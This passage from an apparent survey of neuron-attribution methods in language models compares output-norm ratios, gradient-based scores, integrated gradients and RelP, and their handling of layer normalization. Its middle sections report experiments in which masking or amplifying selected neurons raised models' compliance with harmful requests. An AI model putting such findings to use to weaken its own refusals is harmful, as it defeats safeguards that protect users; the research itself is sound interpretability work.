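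If the contributions are perpendicular, the squares of the ratios sum to one instead. Neurons A, B and C in the opening example have ratios of 0.31, 0.16 and 0.94, which sum to 1.41. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer. If their contributions were perpendicular and equal in length, each ratio would be about 0.008 and the ratios would sum to about 120.

When neurons partly cancel, the norm of one neuron's contribution divided by the norm of the output can exceed one. Suppose one neuron adds (5, 0) and another adds (−4, 0). The output is (1, 0), so the ratios are 5 and 4. The contribution score of Wang and colleagues gives 5/9 and 4/9. These scores sum to one, but they are shares of the sum of the two contributions' norms, not shares of the output.

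A neuron's true share of the output is the dot product of its contribution with the whole output, divided by the squared length of the output. In the canceling pair, the shares are 5 and −4, which sum to one and show that the second neuron's contribution opposes the output. Computing this score requires the direction of the contribution as well as its length.

Gao and colleagues use the name CETT for a ratio that describes one neuron, but the name comes from *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), where it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and describes a set of neurons. Zhang and colleagues calculate the relative error from dropping every neuron whose output norm falls below a threshold. They add up those neurons' contributions, then divide the length of the sum by the length of the MLP's output. For a set with only one neuron, this is the ratio that Gao and colleagues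 use. For a larger set, the error also depends on how the neurons' contributions combine, because they can cancel each other. For example, dropping one neuron that adds (5, 0) and another that adds (−5, 0) causes no error, although each has a large ratio of its own.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* departs further from the original definition, using a·‖w‖ with no denominator, and expands the acronym as "Contribution Estimation Through Token-level Traits". Even papers that include the denominator describe it loosely. Gao and colleagues call it the norm of the "total hidden state", which could mean the residual stream, but their equation uses the MLP's output.

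### Hallucination neurons

The best-known use of the ratio is the search for "H-Neurons" by Gao and colleagues. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. GPT-4o then marked the words in each response that contained the actual answer. For every neuron, the researchers averaged the ratio over the marked tokens and, separately, over the rest of the response.

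The logistic regression was trained to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong answers from all other tokens. This excludes neurons that are active on any factual answer or throughout a response.

The output norm affects this regression only through the penalty on the coefficients. Since ‖w‖ is constant for a given neuron, a regression without a penalty would make the same predictions whether or not ‖w‖ was included, because the neuron's coefficient would adjust. With the penalty, if two neurons' unstandardized ratios are always proportional, the regression keeps the neuron with the larger ratio and drops the other.

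The table gives the accuracy of the resulting classifiers, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets. NQ-Open contains general factual questions, BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and NonExist contains questions about invented entities.

| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
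| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Classifiers on the H-Neurons outperform classifiers on random neurons in 23 of the 24 comparisons, which is strong evidence that the selected neurons carry a signal. Both sets of classifiers used the ratio, so the comparisons don't test whether it works better than other scores. Nobody seems to have rerun the selection with raw activations or plain output norms.

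To test for a causal role, Gao and colleagues multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or complied with a harmful request. All four generally became more common as the factor increased. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones, though some curves dipped or reversed. The paper gives no matching curves for random neurons. The selection also depended on the intervention, because the researchers set the penalty strength partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the chosen neurons suppressed.

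Gao and colleagues also derive that if a neuron supplies only a tiny part of its layer's output, multiplying its activation by some factor multiplies its ratio by nearly the same factor. They conclude that the factor has a linear relationship with the neuron's "functional importance", but the derivation covers only length. The linear approximation also fails when the neuron's contribution is large. Tripling the activation of neuron C in the opening example raises its ratio only from 0.94 to 0.99, because C makes up most of the denominator.

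### Re-examining the H-Neurons

In September 2026, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* repeated the search in Gemma-3-4B and in MedGemma-4B, a medical version of the same model. A classifier trained on Gemma's TriviaQA answers, using only nine neurons, still detected hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on correct and hallucinated answers) was 71.2% on TriviaQA, 65.3% on NQ-Open and 78.1% on BioASQ. The original accuracies for Gemma-3-4B were 76.9%, 70.7% and 71.0%. The paper claims to exceed the original detection gaps on two of the datasets, but it compares a classifier's lead over chance on one measure with a difference between two accuracies, which is a different quantity.

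The paper also concludes, on thinner evidence, that suppressing the neurons has a larger causal effect than suppressing random ones. Setting the nine neurons to zero lowered Gemma's accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. In MedGemma, suppression lowered accuracy on BioASQ by 0.9 points, but zeroing random neurons raised it by 1.8. The significance tests compare suppression with no intervention, so they support an effect of the group as a whole but not one larger than that of random neurons. The scoring rule also counts refusals as wrong answers, so part of the drop could come from the model refusing more often.

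The case against a unique set of hallucination neurons is much stronger:

- Of the 22 neurons that the regression selected in Gemma across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron outside the selection.
- Refitting on resampled data gave different sets. On average, two sets shared between 45% and 69% of the neurons that appeared in either.
- With a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection stayed at the top.
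- No neuron appeared in the selections for all three datasets.

The choice of score could matter most when several neurons carry nearly the same signal. A different normalization could then change which neuron a paper reports, with little change in accuracy.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* tested whether the classifiers transfer between six kinds of question in five models. It measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.783 when the training and test questions were of the same kind, but 0.563 when they were of different kinds. The original study used only factual questions, whereas this one also included moral judgments, financial sentiment and security flaws in code, and not every wrong answer to those is a hallucination in the usual sense. This difference may have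 contributed to the drop. The missing denominator may have too, because without it the classifier's inputs vary with the overall size of the MLP's output, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### What a length leaves out

A length has no direction. If g is the gradient of the target with respect to the residual stream at the neuron's layer, the first-order effect of the neuron's contribution is

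(a·w) · g = |a| · ‖w‖ · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the contribution and the gradient. On one token, all the neurons in a layer share the same g. The output-norm score therefore drops only the cosine, and it ranks neurons by the largest first-order effect they could have if they all pointed straight along g.

That is a reasonable upper limit, but real effects can fall far below it. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and in a space that large a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any fixed direction. A contribution with a cosine of 1/4 would have 16 times the effect of an equally long one with a cosine of 1/64. Ranking by length works well only if neurons differ more in length than in how closely they align with the target. A very long contribution can also matter by enlarging the divisor in layer normalization, as neuron C did.

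*Neuron Persona Library* varied the direction of a vector added to Qwen3-8B's residual stream while keeping its length nearly fixed. For each of the model's 442,368 MLP neurons, the experiment added a multiple of the neuron's output vector and asked the model "Who are you?" The added vector started at 1.25 times the stream's median length at that layer and was shortened if the reply was incoherent. Each neuron had one run with a positive multiple and one with a negative multiple. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" in the positive run for neuron 271 of layer 7.

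Vectors of similar length can therefore have very different effects. But these pushes are probably far larger than any a single neuron produces in normal use, and the replies are somewhat unstable. Of 580 clear personas, 536 reappeared in reruns that changed only the batching of the prompts.

Wang and colleagues measured the direction of a neuron's contribution as well as its length. Their "effective score" is the dot product of the contribution with the embedding of the correct answer, so it is positive when the neuron pushes towards that answer and negative when it pushes away. The score leaves out normalization and everything that later layers do. In BLOOMZ-7B, they looked at neurons with a positive activation on the same prompt in all ten languages. This group had the highest average contribution scores. But on English questions that the model had to answer from a made-up fact in the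 prompt, the group's effective scores ranged from −0.94 to 1.85 and averaged only 0.07. A group of neurons with long contributions can therefore include some that push strongly towards the right answer and some that push strongly away from it.

Removing the whole group, 8.69% of the neurons, cut English accuracy on these questions from 96.2% to 11.0%, while removing a random 15% cut it only to 94.8%. The group clearly matters, but Wang and colleagues chose it by the sign of the activations, so this result supports their contribution score only indirectly. The damage may also be quite general. On a German test with three possible answers, removing the corresponding neurons left accuracy at 3.5%, far below chance, which suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

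Knowing when a neuron fires doesn't reveal its direction either. Shone and Dunlap compared what the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (L28 n2760) adds to the residual stream with an automated description of the inputs that activate it. The description doesn't mention "John", and the neuron's output norm wouldn't help. To find out what this neuron does, a researcher has to examine the vector a·w, including its sign.

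The direction of a neuron's output vector can also be used to steer a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, then steered models with those neurons' output vectors. This worked about as well as trained steering methods.

### The case for ignoring the target

Shi and colleagues give two reasons for using the output norm instead of gradient-based scores. The output norm doesn't depend on a particular loss or target response, so it allows consistent comparisons across languages, datasets and types of input. It also avoids backward passes, whose signals they think may be noisy and unstable.

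A score computed without a target suits model compression, where the aim is to preserve all of the model's behavior and any single target would be too narrow. A score that needs only a forward pass also takes less compute. But a researcher who asks which neurons produce refusals already has a target, and a score without one can't distinguish a neuron that promotes refusal from an equally active one that opposes it or handles grammar.

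Shi and colleagues reintroduce the target through their choice of data. They list the top 3% of neurons in each layer on harmful requests, then remove any that are also in the top 3% on harmless ones. During the search, they also use a prompt that tells the model to refuse. Comparing the two datasets largely replaces a gradient as the way to link neurons to the target, but it can also select neurons that only recognize harmful topics or respond to the instruction.

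Their masking experiment shows that the procedure finds neurons that matter for safety. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking the selected neurons raised the success rate of harmful requests from 19.57% to 58.44% when the harm was mainly in the text, and from 30.71% to 51.23% when it was mainly in the image. Masking random neurons from the same layers gave success rates of 20.74% and 26.11%, respectively. Scores on a multilingual math test were identical after either kind of masking.

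Shi and colleagues cite this experiment to defend the output norm, but it tests the whole procedure, including the removal of neurons that are prominent on harmless inputs. Raw activation might have done nearly as well with the same data, since Shilov and colleagues found that output norms add almost nothing to raw activation in Llama-3.1-8B. To defend the output norm over gradients, Shi and colleagues would have to mask an equal number of neurons chosen by gradient, but they compare only with randomly chosen neurons.

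## Gradient-based attribution and its own hidden choices

The output norm measures how long a neuron's contribution is but ignores where it points. The gradient of a target brings the direction back in. Let m(u) be the value of the target when a researcher sets one neuron's activation to u on a given token and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Near the neuron's actual activation a, the curve m(u) is close to its tangent:

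m(u) ≈ m(a) + (u − a) · ∂m/∂a

Setting u = 0 and rearranging gives

m(a) − m(0) ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

The left side is the effect of zero ablation, and the right side is gradient × activation. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon et al., 2025) derives its score this way, with the probability of the correct answer as the target.

The tangent leaves out the curvature of m. Doubling the length of a neuron's contribution roughly doubles the estimate but quadruples the error, so the estimate is least reliable for neurons with long contributions, which are often the ones a researcher most wants to rank correctly.

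The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how much the target would change if the activation rose by one unit. A neuron with an activation of zero can have a large gradient even though switching it off does nothing. When Shilov and colleagues compared scores, the gradient alone covered 6.31% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for gradient × activation and 2.72% for activation alone.

The estimate also depends on which variable one uses for the derivative. In gated MLPs, Yamamoto and colleagues score the gate input z = gate · x instead of the activation a. Setting z to zero also sets a to zero, so the two scores estimate the same ablation. But with SiLU, the score for z is 1 + z(1 − s) times the score for a, where s is the sigmoid of z. This factor is 1.24 at z = 2 and −0.76 at z = −2, so the two scores can differ in sign.

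### Saturation and overshoot

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates saturation with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose the target is this function of a neuron's activation, and the activation is 2. Switching the neuron off lowers the target from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so gradient × activation is also zero.

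Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe the opposite error, overshoot, in which gradient × activation overstates a neuron's effect. If the target is ReLU(a − 1) and the neuron's activation a is 1.1, switching the neuron off lowers the target by 0.1. The gradient is 1, so gradient × activation gives 1.1, eleven times the true effect.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

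Integrated gradients deals with both errors by averaging the gradient along a path. For a single neuron, the path runs from a reference value a₀ to the actual activation:

(a − a₀) × (average of ∂m/∂a between a₀ and a)

With a₀ = 0, this equals m(a) − m(0), the exact ablation effect, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, researchers average over a finite number of steps. In the overshoot example, ten equal steps give 0.11 and five give 0.22. A single step, taken at the actual activation, gives 1.1, the same as gradient × activation.

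Following this path for each neuron separately would take longer than ablating the neuron, since every step needs a forward and a backward pass. To save time, researchers move many neurons along the path together. The scores then add up to the effect of moving all of them, but one neuron's score may no longer equal the effect of removing that neuron:

| Target | Activations | Effect of switching off | Gradient × activation | Integrated gradients |
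|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a − 1) | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a₁ − a₂) | 1 and 1 | 0 for either, 1 for both | 0 each | 0.5 each |

In the last row, either neuron alone is enough to keep the target at 1. Ablating one neuron at a time therefore gives both a score of zero, while integrated gradients splits the credit between them. Real models also contain neurons that back each other up. In the group that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an", removing any one neuron did almost no damage, but removing several disrupted the prediction.

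Dhamdhere and colleagues apply the same idea to the model's input. To compute their score, conductance, they move the input gradually from a baseline, such as a black image or an all-zero word embedding, to its real value, and count only the part of the change in the output that flows through a given neuron. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that conductance can be computed more simply by multiplying the gradient at the neuron by the change in its activation since the last step, then adding up these products over all steps.

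Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks use two other versions instead:

- IG-inputs also moves the input, but it averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the total change in the neuron's activation.
- IG-activations moves the activations themselves and leaves the input alone.

Conductance and IG-inputs agree when the activation changes at a constant rate along the path, but otherwise they can differ considerably. Suppose a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and then stays at 1, while the gradient is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second. Conductance gives 4 × 1 = 4, but IG-inputs gives 2 × 1 = 2.

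All of these methods need several passes per prompt. On a small image classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues' implementation took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 with 100. Multiplying the gradient by the change from the reference took 14 seconds, though they say better batching would narrow the gap. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient × activation because integrated gradients would take too much computation to run for every neuron in models with 4 to 20 billion parameters.

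Expected Gradients is a version that needs less compute because it takes the gradient at only one random point on the path for each example. Its estimate is right on average, but any single sample is noisy. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) compared several gradient methods with a ranking they trained directly to preserve the model's behavior. The weaker methods' rankings differed from the trained one for whole MLP blocks but not for attention heads, so the choice of gradient method may matter more for MLPs.

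### RelP, step by step

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, blame the poor accuracy of gradient scores on noisy gradients in deep, highly nonlinear networks. Their method, relevance patching, keeps the forward pass unchanged and simplifies the backward pass. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method concurrently, were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. In a Llama model, it works as follows:

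1. Run the model normally and record its activations.
2. In the backward pass, treat the divisor in each RMSNorm as a constant.
3. Write SiLU(z) as z times the sigmoid of z, and treat the sigmoid as a constant.
4. Treat each attention head's weights, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token, as constants.
5. Halve the gradient wherever two varying quantities multiply each other, as the gate and up factors do in a gated MLP.
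6. Multiply the resulting gradient at each neuron by its activation, or by the difference between its activations on the original prompt and on a counterfactual one.

After these changes, the total score stays the same from layer to layer. If a function is linear and has no constant term, multiplying each input by the function's derivative with respect to that input and adding the products gives the function's value. For f = 3x + 2y at x = 1 and y = 4, the products are 3 and 8, and f is 11. Freezing the divisor makes RMSNorm linear in this sense, and freezing the attention weights does the same for attention, so the total score of each component's inputs equals the total score of its outputs.

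The gated MLP needs step 5 as well. Consider one neuron with a gate input of 2 and an up input of 1. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.88, so the activation is 2 × 0.88 × 1 = 1.76. The table multiplies each input by the derivative of the activation with respect to it:

| Backward pass | Gate input | Up input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary derivative | 2.18 | 1.76 | 3.94 |
| Sigmoid frozen | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 |
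| Sigmoid frozen, gradient halved | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.76 |

Only the last row adds up to the activation. Without the halving, a score would double each time its path went through a gated MLP, so after ten of them it would be 1,024 times too large.

The totals hold for the whole residual stream at one depth, across all token positions. The neurons in one MLP account only for the part of the target that passes through that MLP, because the rest bypasses it along the stream. Adding neuron scores across layers counts some effects twice, because part of an early neuron's effect passes through later neurons, which also get credit for it.

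The scores add up to the target only if the target is linear in the logits (for example, the difference between two of them), the layers have no bias terms, and the reference value is zero. When the reference is a counterfactual prompt, the frozen quantities still come from the original prompt, so the scores may not add up to the actual difference in the target between the two prompts.

Attribution scores can add up to the correct total and still be individually wrong. *Matryoshka attribution* cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods such as integrated gradients, whose scores are linear and add up to the change in the output. According to the theorem, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes.

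RelP gives a neuron no credit for effects that pass through the quantities that the method freezes, such as changing which tokens an attention head attends to, or changing the divisor, as neuron C did in the opening example. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also list several alternative rules for linear layers, including one that gives more weight to positive contributions, so two papers that both use RelP could report different scores.

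### The reference value

Gradient × activation compares a neuron's activation with zero. The general form is (a − a₀) · ∂m/∂a, where the reference a₀ can also be the neuron's mean activation or its activation on a counterfactual prompt. Choosing a reference acts as a normalization because it subtracts a different amount from each neuron's activation.

Suppose two neurons both have a gradient of 1. The first has an activation of 5 whether the sentence's subject is singular or plural. The second has an activation of 3 when the subject is singular and 0 when it is plural. On the singular sentence, the neurons score 5 and 3 with a reference of zero, but 0 and 3 with the plural sentence as the reference. The ranking reverses because the zero reference measures how much each neuron supports the model's output, while the plural reference measures how much each neuron makes the output depend on whether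 the subject is singular or plural.

The sign of a neuron's attribution also depends on the order of subtraction. Arora and colleagues subtract the counterfactual activation from the original to estimate what the neuron adds. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues subtract the original from the counterfactual to estimate the effect of substituting the counterfactual activation.

The attribution score and the ablation test don't always use the same reference value. When Arora and colleagues have no counterfactual prompts, they compute scores against zero but test them by setting neurons to their mean activations. They reached the same overall conclusions when they set neurons to zero instead.

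*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of reference changes a ranking of neurons. It uses RelP to look for neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion parameters. The top 50 neurons were in the same order with the zero reference as with the counterfactual reference, and the two top-1,024 lists had 944 neurons in common.

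The design of the experiment may explain much of this agreement. The target was the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. A neuron that favors "is" equally on every prompt therefore scores positive with singular subjects and negative with plural ones. Averaging over equal numbers of both cancels these scores, and subtracting a counterfactual activation removes them directly. The choice of reference could matter more on text without this balance.

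### Signed and absolute scores

The same cancellation can hide an important neuron. Suppose neuron D has a score of +2 on 50 prompts and −2 on another 50, while neuron E has a score of +0.5 on all 100.

| Way of averaging | D | E | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the signed scores | 0 | 0.5 | E |
| Average, then take the absolute value | 0 | 0.5 | E |
| Take absolute values, then average | 2 | 0.5 | D |

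If the estimates are accurate, switching D off changes the target by 2 on every prompt, four times as much as switching E off, but the changes cancel in the average. A researcher who wants to find every neuron that affects individual answers therefore has to take absolute values before averaging.

Onami and colleagues average signed scores over training prompts and keep the top 0.5% of neurons, which leaves out neurons like D and any that consistently lower the probability of the right answer. Yao and colleagues also rank by signed average, because they want neurons that support agreement. Yamamoto and colleagues take the highest signed score over the tokens of each prompt, so a neuron with scores of +1 on one token and −10 on another counts as +1. Shilov and colleagues select neurons by absolute value before they combine prompts, which avoids cancellation.

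### The target

Changing the target from a token's log probability to its probability p multiplies every gradient by p, because ∂p/∂a = p · ∂(log p)/∂a. All neurons on a prompt share this factor, so their ranking on that prompt stays the same. The ranking can change after averaging across prompts, because p varies between prompts. The same can happen when researchers divide output norms by a length that varies from token to token.

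For a model that chooses between two tokens, the table gives the weights as the first-order effect of adding one unit to the correct token's logit. The margin is the correct token's logit minus the other's. The last column multiplies the probability score by p again, as Yamamoto and colleagues do to give more weight to prompts that the model answers confidently.

| p | Margin | Log probability | Probability | Probability score times p |
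|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

An average of log-probability scores mostly reflects prompts that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, while an average of probability scores mostly reflects only the uncertain ones. Even with the extra factor of p, prompts where p is 0.99 count for much less than those where it is 0.50, because at 0.99 the probability barely changes with the logits.

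The same saturation makes the estimates too small. If one neuron adds 7 to the margin and nothing else separates the two tokens, p is 0.999. Switching the neuron off lowers p to 0.5, which reduces the log probability by 0.69, but gradient × activation estimates a drop of 0.006. If the target is the margin instead, gradient × activation gives the correct value, 7.

With more than two tokens, the choice between log probability and margin can change how neurons rank on a single prompt. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One neuron adds 2 to the third token's logit, and another subtracts 1 from the second's. Their first-order effects on the top token's log probability are −0.4 and +0.3, so the first neuron ranks higher by absolute value. Their effects on the margin between the top two tokens are 0 and +1, which reverses the order.

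Shilov and colleagues tried three targets in their search for groups of neurons. The log probability of the model's top token, their usual target, did best. The log probability of the token that came next in the text covered 8.88% of prompts, and the margin between the top two tokens covered 8.74%. They select neurons separately on each prompt, so the weighting of prompts can't explain these differences. Their ablation tests measure changes in the whole distribution over next tokens, which may favor the top token's log probability over the margin. All three targets did much better than leaving the gradient out.

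### Direct and total effects

A neuron can affect the output by adding to the residual stream, by changing what later attention heads carry, or by changing the input to later MLPs. An ordinary gradient includes all these routes and so estimates the neuron's total effect. Yao and colleagues block the routes through later MLPs by treating their outputs as constants in the backward pass. They call the result a direct effect, although it still includes routes through attention.

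The direct score underrates neurons that work through later MLPs. The total score credits the same effect to both an early neuron and the later neurons that pass it on, so one effect can put several neurons on the list.

Yao and colleagues recomputed the ranking for Pythia-1b with the gradient flowing through later MLPs. The new ranking shared 42 of its top 50 neurons with the original, but only 356 of its top 1,024. Agreement on the strongest candidates is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the rest of the list. Changing the reference had much less effect.

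All 18 neurons in the final agreement circuit were in the top 35 under both versions and under integrated gradients with eight steps, which shared 44 of its top 50 neurons with RelP. The circuit neurons' high ranks partly reflect how they were selected, because a high RelP score was one of the two ways for a neuron to become a candidate.

The paper's main conclusion, that the agreement circuit shrinks during training, holds under both versions. Mean-ablating a pool of 1,024 neurons added to the effect of ablating the attention heads. At an early checkpoint, the top 16 neurons captured 12.2% of that added effect, or 10.8% with total-effect scores. By the end of training, the figures were 51.7% and 54.9%. These results come from one model and one grammatical task, and the two versions could differ more on tasks that depend on several MLPs in sequence.

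## How layer normalization alters the scores

Ordinary gradient × activation accounts for a neuron's effect on the divisor in layer normalization, while RelP treats the divisor as constant. In the opening example, this difference alone moves neuron C from a tie for last place to first. The change in rank comes from the derivative of the normalization step.

### The derivative

Let x be the residual stream, with d coordinates and length ‖x‖, and let γ be the learned gains. If we ignore ε, RMSNorm turns each coordinate xᵢ into γᵢxᵢ/r, where r = ‖x‖/√d is the divisor.

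Since r² is the sum of the squared coordinates divided by d, a small increase in coordinate xⱼ changes r at the rate xⱼ/(d·r). The quotient rule then gives

∂RMSNorm(x)ᵢ/∂xⱼ = (γᵢ/r) · (δᵢⱼ − xᵢxⱼ/‖x‖²)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. As a matrix, this is

diag(γ) · (√d/‖x‖) · (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

When this matrix multiplies a small change in the stream, the right-hand factor removes the part of the change that lies along x. The middle factor divides what is left by r, and diag(γ) multiplies each coordinate by its gain.

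LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. If x̃ is the stream after this subtraction and 1 is the vector of all ones, the derivative is

diag(γ) · (√d/‖x̃‖) · (I − 11ᵀ/d − x̃x̃ᵀ/‖x̃‖²)

The extra term removes any change that adds the same amount to every coordinate.

The factor √d/‖x‖ shrinks as the stream's norm ‖x‖ grows, so a contribution of the same size has less effect. This is why neuron B's frozen-norm score fell when the stream grew.

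The part of a contribution parallel to the stream has no first-order effect on the normalized copy, because it makes the stream longer without changing its direction. If the whole contribution points along the stream, removing it does not change the normalized copy, even if it supplied half of the stream's length. It can still affect the model in later layers, because what they add has a smaller effect on the direction of a longer stream.

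A neuron can also affect the target only by changing the divisor, as neuron C does.

### Two scores and the difference between them

Suppose the target m is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the final normalized stream, as a logit is. Let c = a·w be a neuron's contribution, and let F be its frozen-norm score, which is the same weighted sum applied to γ ⊙ c/r (⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate). Multiplying c by the full derivative gives

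score with the norm differentiated = F − m · (c · x)/‖x‖²

The fraction (c · x)/‖x‖² is the contribution's share of the stream. It works like a neuron's true share of the MLP's output, with the stream in place of the output, so the shares of all the contributions sum to one. For the opening example, where m = 0.857:

| Contribution | Frozen score | Share of the stream | Share × m | Differentiated score |
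|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial stream | 0.571 | 6/49 | 0.105 | 0.466 |
| A | 0 | 4/49 | 0.070 | −0.070 |
| B | 0.286 | 3/49 | 0.052 | 0.233 |
| C | 0 | 36/49 | 0.630 | −0.630 |
| Total | 0.857 | 1 | 0.857 | 0 |

The totals in the last row follow from a general rule. Multiplying the stream by a positive number k leaves its normalized copy unchanged, so m(kx) = m(x). The derivative of m(kx) with respect to k is therefore zero, and at k = 1 it equals x · ∇m. Since x is the sum of all the contributions, their scores c · ∇m also sum to zero.

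This proof requires only that m depends on the normalized stream, so it covers log probabilities as well as logits. The sum has to include everything added to the stream: the token's embedding, the attention outputs, any biases and every neuron's output. The proof covers only direct effects on the final stream, so scores that include effects through later layers need not cancel.

Freezing the divisor, as RelP does, makes the scores sum to m instead, provided that m is linear in the normalized stream and LayerNorm adds no bias.

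*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) proves a version of the zero-sum result that keeps ε. The scores of LayerNorm's inputs sum to ε/(ε + variance) times the total score of its outputs. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, the inputs receive only 0.001% of that total. The paper calls this a "relevance collapse" and proposes freezing the divisor to prevent it.

Whether this collapse to zero is a defect depends on what the scores are for. Explaining how the model built up a logit requires scores that sum to that logit, which means freezing the norm. But a researcher who wants to predict the effect of a small change in a neuron should differentiate the norm, because the model recomputes the divisor when the neuron changes. The total should then be zero, since strengthening every contribution by 1% would leave the normalized stream unchanged.

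The correction is m times the share. If m is the difference between two logits, the choice of score therefore matters more when that difference is large, especially for contributions that make up much of the stream. If the two tokens are tied, m is zero and the two scores agree exactly.

### Removing the whole contribution

Neither score gives the exact effect of removing a contribution. For a target that is linear in the final normalized stream, however, the exact direct effect is easy to calculate:

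m − (m − F) · ‖x‖/‖x − c‖

where ‖x − c‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(c · x) + ‖c‖². For neuron B, this gives 0.857 − 0.571 × 7/√44 = 0.254, the same as the ablation in the opening example. Besides the stream itself, the formula needs only F, c · x and ‖c‖ for each neuron, so a researcher can apply it to every neuron without running the model again. For neurons in the last layer of a Llama-style model, the direct effect is also the total effect.

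The formula also explains why gradient × activation gave A and C about twice their true effects in the long stream. Neither neuron adds to the target's coordinate, and both are perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so each adds ‖c‖² to the stream's squared length. This amount grows with the square of the neuron's activation. The slope of a square at any point is twice its average slope from zero to that point, so the estimate is about twice the true effect when the neuron's share is small. Above a share of about 0.62, the estimate understates the size of the effect. In the short stream, C has a share of 0.73, and the estimate is −0.630 while the true effect is −0.807.

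Removing C also amplifies everything else in the stream. This is one source of self-repair, in which the rest of a model partly makes up for a missing component.

### Does freezing the norm give better rankings?

Ali and colleagues tested freezing the divisor separately from their other change, freezing the attention weights. They scored the words of a text (or the nodes of a graph), then started with a blank input and restored the highest-scoring words or nodes first. A better ranking should raise the probability of the correct class sooner, which gives a larger area under the probability curve.

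Freezing the divisor improved the result on all nine datasets. On a set of movie reviews, the area rose from 0.847 to 0.907, compared with 0.855 from freezing only the attention weights. On tweets labeled by emotion, it rose from 0.652 to 0.735, compared with 0.675 from freezing only the attention weights. Freezing the divisor also helped on all nine datasets in a second test, which removed the lowest-scoring words first and measured how much the model's output changed.

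This is good evidence that freezing the norm can improve a ranking, even though freezing omits a real effect. But the scores were for inputs rather than neurons, and the models were small classifiers, most of which used BERT embeddings. Restoring words to a blank text also changes the input far more than switching off one neuron does, so the first-order accuracy of the differentiated score may matter less in that test.

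Rezaei Jafari and colleagues have since applied the frozen divisor to language models in RelP. They also freeze several other steps, so their results don't show how much freezing the divisor contributes.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in real models behave much like neuron C. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have long output vectors but hardly favor any token over another. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the model's output distribution, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. Weight decay penalizes long output vectors, so Stolfo and colleagues suspected that these neurons did something useful that didn't show up in their effect on individual logits.

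To find entropy neurons, researchers took the cosine between each neuron's output vector, w, and the vector that the model uses to compute each token's logit, then calculated the variance of each neuron's cosines across the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron adds nearly the same amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. Entropy neurons have both a low variance and a large norm, ‖w‖.

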